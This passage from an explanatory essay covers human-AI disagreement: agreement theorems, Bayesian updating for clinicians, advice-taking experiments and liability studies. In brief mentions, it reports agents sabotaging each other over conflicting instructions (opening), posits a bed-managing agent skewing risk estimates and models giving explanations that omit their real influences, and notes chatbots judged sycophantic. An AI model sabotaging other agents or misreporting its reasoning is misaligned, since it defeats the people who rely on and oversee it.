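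Unclear authority is the most familiar of the four. In Anthropic's conflicting-task experiment, agents with incompatible instructions for the same software sabotaged each other, and most managers have seen a milder version between two departments. The usual remedy is a common superior, but appointing one of the agents may not be enough. In the game experiment, Anthropic instructed one agent to act as chief executive and the rest to take assignments from it, and this made little difference to the result. Somebody also has to know which agents are there. When employees bring in agents without approval, as 29% in Microsoft's survey said they had, two agents can work against each other in the same company without the people who could overrule them knowing that either exists.

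## What theory says an agent should do when another disagrees

An old argument holds that if two agents are honest and reasonable, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence, and both should keep revising their opinions until they agree. This challenges the case for managing disagreement, which assumes that disagreements last until somebody steps in. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson argue that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so hearing it should remove any difference that comes from having different information. On this view, a doctor and a diagnostic system that still disagree after hearing each other don't need an arbiter, because at least one of them must be reasoning badly.

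### Aumann's theorem

The objection rests on a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior probabilities (those held before seeing any evidence), and their posterior probabilities (those held afterwards) for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

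Suppose the four abstract possibilities in Aumann's example are equally common types of patient, and types 1 and 4 have a blood clot. The doctor can tell from her examination whether a patient belongs to types 1 and 2 or to types 3 and 4. The system can identify type 4 from its scan but cannot distinguish between the other three.

| Patient type | Clot? | Doctor's probability | System's probability |
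|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

A patient of type 1 arrives. The doctor puts the chance of a clot at 1/2 and the system puts it at 1/3. They disagree even though they share a prior and each knows the other's figure. The theorem doesn't apply because the figures are not common knowledge. As far as the system can tell, the patient might be of type 3, in which case the doctor would not know whether the system's figure was 1/3 or 1.

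The table also shows why the theorem is true. Averaged over all four types, the doctor's figure and the system's figure must each equal the real share of patients with clots, which is 1/2. The system's figure is 1/3 for three quarters of patients and 1 for the other quarter, which averages to 1/2. For the system's figure to be common knowledge here, it would have to be the same for all four types, so it would have to be 1/2. Aumann's proof generalizes this argument. If two posteriors are common knowledge, each is constant over the same set of possibilities, so both equal the event's probability within that set.

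The doctor and the system now tell each other their probabilities. The doctor says 1/2, but the system learns nothing from this, since she would say the same about any patient. The system says 1/3, which rules out type 4. She had already ruled that out, so she says 1/2 again. From this the system can infer that the patient is not of type 3, because she would then have dropped to 0 once type 4 was excluded. The patient must therefore be of type 1 or 2, and the system moves to 1/2.

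Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied exchanges of this kind in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) and restated their result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that the exchange must eventually end in agreement. For any number n, they could construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. Two ideal reasoners who keep restating their positions therefore aren't necessarily stuck, which is one more reason to be wary of procedures that stop a debate after a fixed number of rounds.

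The probability they agree on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Suppose the doctor has seen one fair coin land, the system has seen another, and they are asked whether the coins match. Each says 1/2, so they agree at once and neither has a reason to change its answer. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would have known the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, because with probability 1 the parties reach the pooled result in a single step. But this presumably depends on their sharing exact probabilities. Different evidence nearly always produces slightly different probabilities, so an exact probability reveals the evidence behind it, whereas a label such as "high risk" reveals much less.

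### What agreement costs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked in 2005 how long such a conversation takes. He had conjectured that it might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. Instead he proved that two agents with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of

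1/(δε²).

Two agents need roughly 1,000 messages at most to bring their estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, however much either of them knows. The number is bounded because their estimates can only improve so much. When one agent reports an estimate and the other updates on it, the listener's new estimate draws on at least as much information as the speaker's. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability δ or more, the average square of the listener's estimate, taken over all possible situations, is at least δε² higher than the speaker's. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so that average can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such steps, which is 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1.

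The messages can be as short as two bits each. Two AI agents can easily exchange a thousand of them, but that is far too many for a doctor with a patient waiting.

For N agents, the number of messages is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross between any two agents. In a group of a hundred with one coordinator, d is 2 and Nd² is 400. If each agent can only pass messages to the next one around a ring, d is 99 and Nd² is about 980,000. The reporting lines that limit the number of working relationships also let the group reach agreement with far fewer messages.

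*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) presents methods for reaching agreement that run in polynomial time and require no assumptions about how the evidence is distributed. Before that, computation had looked like a worse obstacle than communication, because Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). He called the method impractical.

None of these results guarantees that the agents will be right. Aaronson says he asks only whether they agree with each other, and he notes that two agents who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree without communicating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

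Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the analysis to groups that have many things to agree on and no common prior. In the model of Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, N agents, some of them human, must come within ε of each other on each of M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. He proved that in the worst case any method requires at least on the order of

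M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the objectives doubles this minimum. Going from ten people and ten AI agents to ten people and a hundred agents multiplies it by about 30, much like the number of pairs. Nayebi concludes that developers should seek agreement on a short list of values, because encoding all human values is intractable.

The bound supports that conclusion less than it seems to. It implies that hard cases exist, but not how common they are. It is also small in absolute terms. With 100 agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 6.6 million bits if one ignores the unstated constant, which is less than a megabyte. In the comments on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of the work, one participant argued that training a model on text in advance doesn't evade the bound, because the bits still have to be obtained at some point. Another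 agreed but replied that 30 trillion tokens of text amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, so some bits are far easier to obtain than others. The bits that are hard to obtain are those that people have to supply.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, derives the N² bound from a uniform common prior and counts each pair's communication separately. This looks too pessimistic when one message can inform everybody. By Aaronson's formula, if agents share a prior and report to one coordinator, the number of messages they need grows only in proportion to N. The N² bound probably fits groups in which each pair has its own matter to settle, which is also when the number of disputes grows as fast as the number of pairs.

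Nayebi also proved that agents can reach agreement within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. A medical record with 100 yes-or-no entries has about 10³⁰ possible states, so this guarantee has no practical value unless the problem has more structure. For two agents with limited computing power who share a prior and only need to come within 0.5 of each other on one task, he calculates a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. That is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that many steps. But he also proves that methods of this family need at least exponentially many steps in some specially constructed cases where the agents' priors differ only slightly, as they might over a very rare danger.

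### Which conditions fail

If two agents still disagree after a long exchange, at least one of the theorem's conditions must be unmet. Several are usually unmet between people and AI systems.

A common prior is a much stronger condition than it sounds. Aaronson points out that it requires agents to share probabilities for every reading of an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. If two agents start with opposite views of a source's honesty, so the same statements drive their beliefs apart, they do not have a common prior. There is also no reason to expect a doctor and a neural network to have one, since they acquired their starting assumptions in completely different ways. Aumann thought his theorem might count against the idea of common priors, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily. He didn't find this conclusive, because those people may suspect each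 other of systematic errors in reasoning.

Defenders of common priors reply, in an argument Aaronson takes from Cowen and Hanson, that differences in priors are really differences in experience. They argue that two people had the same prior before a teacher, a career or some other influence made their priors differ. Taken to its conclusion, the argument leaves only differences in genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that other genes would have reversed. This is a good reason to be modest about one's own prior. But neither a doctor nor a model can list the experience that shaped its judgment, so the argument doesn't help them reach agreement in the time they have.

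The common knowledge assumption fails too. Hospital alerts usually go only from the system to the doctor, so the system never receives her estimate. Even a two-way exchange would work only if each party knew what the other would have said about every possible patient. In the example with four types, the system learned from the doctor's repeated 1/2 because it knew she would have said 0 about type 3. Nayebi drops the common prior but keeps this requirement in his main model, and few doctors could meet it when the other party is a neural network. If the doctor and the system also organise patients differently (representational misalignment), they may not understand the question the same way.

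Real conversations are also far from the ideal in how much people expect others to change their minds. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice answers that she thinks 90%. If both were ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%.

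Aumann also assumes that the parties trust each other's reports. A bed-managing agent that skews its risk estimates to keep beds free violates this assumption, and so does a language model whose explanation leaves out what influenced its answer. The theorem also covers only probabilities, and parties who agree on them can still have conflicting plans or goals.

So the objection is wrong as a prediction about hospitals or codebases. It does establish that, in an individual disagreement, it is a mistake to ignore the other party when that party is honest and has information of its own.

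### The doctor's update

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20%, and then the system flags the patient. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of patients who have a clot, and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients like this one, 200 have a clot and the system flags 180 of them. Of the 800 without a clot it flags 40. A flagged patient therefore has a clot in 180 cases out of 220, or about 82%. In symbols, with p for the doctor's probability, s for the sensitivity and f for the rate of false alarms,

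P(clot | flag) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If the system had stayed silent, she should have gone down to about 2.6%.

The doctor starts with her own judgment, p, and adjusts it after the flag by an amount that depends on the system's error rates, so she doesn't have to decide who is right. She ends up agreeing with the system here because a flag is 18 times as likely for a patient with a clot as for one without.

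But the calculation assumes that the system's errors are independent of hers. It uses published rates for patients in general, while s and f should be the rates for patients whom this doctor would put at 20%. Suppose that an old scar can look like a clot on the scan, and that this resemblance made her suspicious. The same scar may mislead the system, so its false-alarm rate among clot-free patients with such scars may be much higher than its average of 5%. With the sensitivity still at 90%, the result changes as follows.

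| False alarms among clot-free patients like this one | Chance of a clot after a flag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the system flags patients like this one equally often whether or not they have a clot, so the doctor's estimate stays at 20%. Shared misses have a similar effect, since they lower s. A system that reads the doctor's own notes is particularly likely to share her errors, because its flag may partly reflect suspicions she recorded there.

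She can avoid the assumption if the hospital recorded doctors' estimates before they saw the flag, along with which patients had a clot. She can then look at past patients whom doctors gave about a 20% chance of a clot and the system then flagged, and calculate the proportion who had one. That proportion already reflects any errors the doctors and the system share. With fifty such patients, its standard error would be about six percentage points.

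### Whether a machine can be a peer

This calculation treats the system as an instrument, like a blood test. Some philosophers ask whether the system should count as something closer to a colleague. They start from peer disagreement between people. Suppose two friends, equally good at arithmetic, split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. On the conciliatory view, both should lose confidence and give the two answers about equal weight, because neither has independent reason to think the other slipped. On the steadfast view, the friend who calculated correctly may stand by her answer, because the bill supports it and her friend's mistake doesn't change that.

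Critics of conciliation object that it makes someone who reasoned well defer partly to someone who reasoned badly. Its defenders reply that someone who has reasoned well often can't tell that she has, and that the disagreement is evidence that should make her check. Critics of the steadfast view object that the friend who got the sum wrong feels just as entitled to stand firm. Its defenders answer that she isn't entitled to, because she is mistaken about what the evidence supports. That may be correct as an account of justification, but it doesn't help a doctor looking at an alert, because she doesn't yet know whether she or the alert is wrong.

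The conciliatory view is more usable, but splitting the difference only makes sense when both parties have judged the same evidence with the same skill. This is rarely true of a doctor and a diagnostic system, since the system may have learned from more scans than the doctor will ever see, and the doctor has talked to the patient. If their evidence is partly separate, the right answer can even lie outside the range of their estimates, because two independent reasons for suspicion are stronger than either alone.

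Grote and Berens (2020) worried about doctors who are contradicted by a machine they can't reason with. As Kempt and colleagues report the argument, these doctors may become reluctant to make independent diagnoses, especially of rare diseases, because being wrong has worse consequences once a system has offered an alternative. A tool meant to improve diagnosis could then make it less precise. A good record of accuracy is reason enough to trust a thermometer, but it may not be enough for a doctor to decide how much weight to give the system's diagnosis of a particular patient, because the record is an average over many patients. A colleague can say which finding persuaded her, and the doctor can check whether that finding means anything in this patient. The average is also least informative about diseases the system has seldom encountered, so the worry about rare diseases remains.

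Kempt and colleagues look for a middle position, using three breast cancer cases to distinguish kinds of conflict. In the first, the doctor has copied the patient's treatment history wrongly, which is a mistake. In the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints, which is a malfunction. In both cases, the solution is to side with whoever made no error. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer but the system finds an early stage, and the doctor can see how it might have reached that result. They call this a meaningful disagreement. It requires the doctor to recognise that the other side is reasonable and that her own knowledge is limited, and to be able to understand how the system reached its diagnosis. Without that understanding, they say, she can no more disagree with the system than with a parrot that repeats what it was trained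 to say.

In a meaningful disagreement, the doctor makes the final decision because only she can bear responsibility, and they grant her a "prerogative to be wrong". But she must give reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion from the system. They consider rejecting one without reasons as bad as dismissing a second opinion from a fellow physician.

Braun and colleagues had already denied that such conflicts are disagreements. They called "conflicting diagnoses" a misnomer, since most diagnoses are judgments under uncertainty and there is seldom a single right way to proceed. Kempt and colleagues reply that doctors experience these conflicts as disagreements, and that a clinic's rules have to account for this. The reply is a fair point about the rules, but it doesn't show that doctors are right to see the conflicts as disagreements.

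Two other difficulties seem more serious. Some systems find patterns in medical images that no doctor can see, so the doctor using one can't follow how it reached its diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues answer that the disagreement still counts as meaningful if she deliberately ordered the analysis, but ordering a test does not make its result easier to understand. Language models create the opposite problem, because their fluent rationales can meet the condition for meaningful disagreement without helping her understand the diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues published in 2022, before language models were common in clinics.

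The way they assign blame is also awkward. They suggest that a doctor who agreed with the system and turned out to be wrong deserves less blame than one who never consulted it. A cautious doctor will agree with the system if agreeing earns leniency and disagreeing requires a justification. That is close to the outcome they fear, in which doctors let the system diagnose first and adopt its answer without forming their own. Requiring reasons for disagreement does protect patients from stubborn doctors, but it would be more even-handed to require reasons for agreement too.

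### Disagreements that can be left alone

All of these positions try to decide how much authority each side should have. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, written after a round table in Oxford in May 2025, argue that this is often the wrong aim. In their example, a 68-year-old patient has symptoms that could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma say that asking who knows more oversimplifies such a case, because the decision also involves values, attitudes to risk and the patient's wishes. Some disagreements may be harmless, or even useful because they make people think again.

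The natural objection is that the patient either goes home or stays, and his heart either is in danger or isn't. Pozzi and Jongsma accept that disagreements about treatment must be handled carefully, but they don't say how to tell which disagreements need resolving.

Decision theory gives part of the answer by showing when a disagreement affects which action is best. Suppose that sending home a patient with a cardiac event is 19 times as bad as admitting one without. Admission is then the better choice whenever the chance of an event is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If a doctor puts the chance at 10% and an AI system puts it at 60%, they disagree sharply, but admission is the better choice on either estimate, so they don't have to settle who is right. If the doctor puts it at 2% instead, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and another test or a senior opinion is worth getting.

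The patient's values help to set that threshold. If he dreads hospitals so much that he would call a missed event only four times as bad as a needless admission, the threshold rises to 20%. The doctor's 10% estimate now favours sending him home, while the system's 60% still favours admission. They now need to resolve a disagreement that they could have ignored before, although neither estimate has changed.

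## Experiments with people who receive contrary advice from machines

Bayes' rule tells a doctor how far to move when a diagnostic system contradicts her. To find out how far people actually move, psychologists usually ask a person for a judgment, show her an adviser's judgment, and let her answer again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe this design as the judge-advisor system. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

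weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an adviser says 160, and she settles on 120. The advice was 60 above her first guess and she moved up by 20, so the weight she gave it is 20/60, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the advice matches her first guess, the formula divides by zero, so it only applies to disagreements.

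Oktar and colleagues report that people in these studies typically give their own judgments too much weight. Giving advice a low weight isn't always a mistake, though. If the person and the adviser are both unbiased and err independently, the best weight on the advice is one half when they are equally accurate, and one third when the adviser's errors have twice the variance of the person's.

On a yes-or-no question, someone can't move partway toward the machine's answer, so researchers count how often people end up with that answer. The count is informative only if researchers separate the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong.

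### Aversion, appreciation and joint performance

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or to the person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

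*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which participants estimated something, such as how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This preference was weaker among professional forecasters and when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

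The results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. But we can't infer from people's preference for one adviser over another whether a machine's help improves their answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

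The combination lost most when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), and it gained when the person was better (g = 0.46). Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single study, whose results are in the first three columns below. The last column is an estimate of how often people chose correctly when only one party was right. It assumes that the person and the AI err independently, and that the combination is always right when both are right and always wrong when both are wrong.

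| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Correct when only one party was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 60% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 86% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI would have been right in about 69% of those contested cases, so people would have done better by always deferring to it. On the birds, people were very good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, people will become worse at settling disagreements with AI systems as those systems overtake them at a task. However, the effects varied enormously between experiments, all of which predate the language models now in use.

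Few newer experiments use language models as advisers. In one, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money, either alone or after discussing it with a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the groups, so a high opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how closely people follow its advice. A donation decision has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether people resist a chatbot when they should.

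### When a second opinion contradicts the machine

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) separately measured over-reliance, which they define as following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which they define as departing from it when it is right. In their first experiment, 428 online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20. Three groups also saw a verdict from another worker on every review, which agreed with the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

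All three groups relied on the AI less than the control group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. With the second opinions that agreed most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these shifts amount to a loss of about 1.6 points in accuracy, though Lu and colleagues found no significant change. If the same shifts held for other models, a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

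Their regression analyzes individual reviews. For the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, its coefficients imply the following chances that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review.

| What the participant saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict only | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion that agreed | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion that disagreed | 67% | 55% |

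Disagreement lowered people's reliance on the AI by 20 points when the AI was right and 24 points when it was wrong, so people barely distinguished mistaken objections from sound ones. Agreement didn't raise reliance. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used the overall rate of agreement to judge how good the AI was, and then trusted it less in general.

Second opinions that contradicted the AI reduced participants' reliance on it about as much when they came from workers who were close to guessing as when they came from much better ones. A worker who agrees with this AI on only 30% of yes-or-no questions can be right on at most those 30% plus the 25% where the AI is wrong, or 55% in total. Participants had little basis for telling the better workers from the worse ones, but doctors are in the same position if their hospital asks for second opinions without recording how accurate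 they are.

This evidence has a serious problem, because most participants must have skimmed the reviews or relied on the labels beside them. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading everything in that time would take a speed of about 2,000 words a minute, many times faster than people read. The results may therefore describe people who had not formed much of an opinion to defend.

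In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, though it actually came from the same human workers. The label made no significant difference to reliance. Accuracy fell significantly below the control group's in two of the four groups, one of which saw a supposed second AI that mostly agreed with the first. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't show how people handle two real AI systems, whose mistakes may overlap more than a person's and a machine's do.

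Asking for a second opinion may work better than always receiving one. In a third experiment, 336 participants saw another worker's verdict only if they clicked a button, and about a third did so at least once. Among the 31 who asked for opinions from workers who mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% in a matched control group, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. The gain in accuracy, from 69% to 73%, could have been due to chance. Although the groups were matched on age, education and similar traits, people who ask for help may still differ in other ways from those who don't.

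### When AI advisers contradict each other

Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI systems about whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of questions, and each was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote out the reasons for each tree's prediction. Three advisers improved people's accuracy over one, but five did not improve it further. People followed wrong advice too readily when the panel was unanimous or nearly unanimous. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while a widely divided panel confused people and made them worse at choosing when to rely on it.

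Five advisers could have helped more if their errors had been independent. A majority of three such advisers would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. When all five agreed, they would be right 98.6% of the time. The trees learned from the same 500 cases, however, so their errors probably overlapped, and a person who sees five matching verdicts can't tell how much. Following a unanimous panel is therefore reasonable, but it fails when the advisers are too alike.

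In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to disagreement within a single AI system. They asked 240 participants to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

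When the parts visibly agreed, people followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. When the parts visibly disagreed, people behaved as if they had seen only the combined advice. Written explanations also made people follow the AI more and raised their accuracy. Accuracy can rise this way even if people get no better at judging when the AI is right. If an AI is right 75% of the time and people become 10 percentage points more likely to follow both its right and its wrong answers, they gain 7.5 points of accuracy from the right answers and lose 2.5 from the wrong ones.

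Mishra and colleagues conclude that visible agreement persuades people without helping them detect errors. Trusting agreement is more reasonable than the experiment makes it look, because in most real systems agreement between separate sources of evidence is a sign of accuracy, and the researchers deliberately removed that connection. The failure to react to disagreement is harder to excuse, because in everyday use it would usually mean ignoring a warning. It also contrasts with Lu and colleagues' results, in which an objection from outside the AI strongly influenced people. One possible reason is that the car buyers still received a single final recommendation, which may have looked as if the AI had already settled its internal conflict.

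### Blame for contradicting a machine

Participants in these experiments lost a few cents at most for being wrong, whereas a radiologist may have to defend her decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

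In the case where both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI is always right unless told otherwise.

The same research group then varied how the radiologist worked, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. When she had also read it before seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so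 jurors were responding to the record of how the radiologist had reached her decision.

These verdicts imply that radiologists have an incentive to follow the AI against their own judgment. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, said in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose a radiologist overrides 1,000 flags, correctly judging that each has a 5% chance of being right. She will miss 50 bleeds. If all 50 patients sue and juries decide as the mock jurors did, she loses about 37 cases with the AI's flag on record, 28 if no AI was involved, and 26 if she recorded her own reading first. If she follows every flag instead, she loses none of these cases, but 950 patients have follow-up tests they didn't need.

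Only one small experiment tests whether keeping a record of the AI's results changes what radiologists do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The researchers wrote the supposed AI's verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong on purpose. In one session they told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete them.

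| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |

Wrong verdicts made the radiologists much less accurate in both conditions, while correct ones made them more accurate. The radiologists did slightly worse when the results were kept, but only the difference in needless follow-ups was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues based that comparison on five radiologists and eight X-rays, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of forty. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them. The direction of the effect fits the mock-juror studies, but its size in practice is unknown.

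Jurors may have been punishing the radiologist for missing an obvious bleed rather than for contradicting a machine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these explanations. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose was. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. The study repeated the design of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had 2,000 American participants.

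Tacconelli and colleagues report that rejecting the AI's advice counted against the doctor only when the AI had recommended the standard dose. But a doctor who rejects that advice also gives an unusual treatment, so the result could reflect the rejection, the treatment, or both. Grouping the averages for the 1,202 American participants by the dose the patient received makes these effects easier to separate.

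| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same treatment and outcome, doctors scored 0.42 points lower if they had contradicted the AI, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. The 248 German physicians in the study clearly penalized disagreement only when the dose was non-standard, and the 1,358 German laypeople only when it was standard. The penalty for a recorded disagreement therefore seems real but modest here, and doctors who follow normal practice still have some protection. All of these experiments involve a patient who was harmed. Doctors who were right to override a machine rarely appear in court, so jurors rarely have the chance to reward them for it.

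### Why people discount a machine after it errs

Oktar and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion arises partly because an error makes people suspect representational misalignment. In their example, a lender who allocates loans by credit score sees that an adviser favours customers with low scores. The lender may infer that the adviser understands the problem differently, and discount even his advice about other customers. A strange error by an algorithm would have the same effect, particularly on people who are confident in their own way of seeing the problem.

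In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisers that differed in whether they recommended the option the participant's values favoured and whether they argued from those values. Participants more often chose an adviser that argued from their values for the opposite option than one that matched them in both recommendation and reasoning. So people attend to an adviser's reasons separately from its recommendation, and some will seek out contradiction if it is argued from their own values. But the experiment was about values and how people choose an adviser, so it doesn't show how people react to an error.

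Other results count against the proposal as a general explanation. In Lu and colleagues' study, participants discounted the AI after seeing only a contrary label, which reveals very little about how either adviser represents a film review. Calling the second adviser a machine made no difference, although people should find it harder to assume that a machine sees the problem as they do. In Mishra and colleagues' study, participants saw direct evidence of how the AI interpreted two kinds of information, yet ignored it when the interpretations conflicted.

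A simpler explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm is equally likely to be 99% or 70% accurate, and a human adviser equally likely to be 80% or 70% accurate. The worse algorithm is 30 times as likely to make an error as the better one, so after one error the chance that she has the better algorithm drops from 50% to about 3%. The chance that she has the better human adviser drops only to 40%. She loses far more confidence in the algorithm than in the human after the same mistake, just by applying Bayes' rule correctly and without considering representations. Bernstein's suspicion that jurors expect perfection fits this explanation.

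Oktar and colleagues also list established explanations for why people underuse advice in general: they know their own reasons better than an adviser's, they sample evidence selectively, and they want to be right. They add misalignment to these explanations. To test it, researchers could build two equally accurate algorithms, one that makes mistakes people commonly make and one that makes mistakes people find bizarre, and tell participants in advance how accurate they are. If participants gave less weight to the second algorithm, and mainly on cases similar to its mistakes, misalignment would explain something that an expectation of perfection doesn't. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

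### Limits of short experiments

Low stakes probably exaggerate deference in some of these experiments. Lu and colleagues paid workers $1.20, plus five cents for each correct answer if they got more than 65% right. Copying the AI every time earned a bonus of 75 cents, while reading carefully and getting every review right earned a dollar. Few people would read nearly 6,000 words for an extra 25 cents. Doctors have stronger reasons to think for themselves, but they also have legal reasons to defer that online workers lack, so it isn't clear whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how often doctors defer.

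The AI advisers in these experiments are either old or built for the study. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model to classify reviews and kept its accuracy modest so that participants would see enough mistakes. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a participant would need about 500 cases to see five errors, which is impractical in a short online study. The results therefore come mostly from machines that people had good reason to doubt. As systems improve, a person who overrides one will more often be wrong and will have fewer chances to learn where it fails.

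Most of the advisers also gave a verdict without any further discussion, whereas a person can question a current language model and ask it to reconsider. The donation experiment allowed conversation but had no right answer, so it can't fill this gap. Participants also couldn't learn much about an adviser in a few minutes. A radiologist who overrides the same system for a year can learn which of its flags to distrust, if somebody tells her what happened to the patients. The mock jurors read a short summary, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other before they decide.

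## Experiments with groups of AI agents

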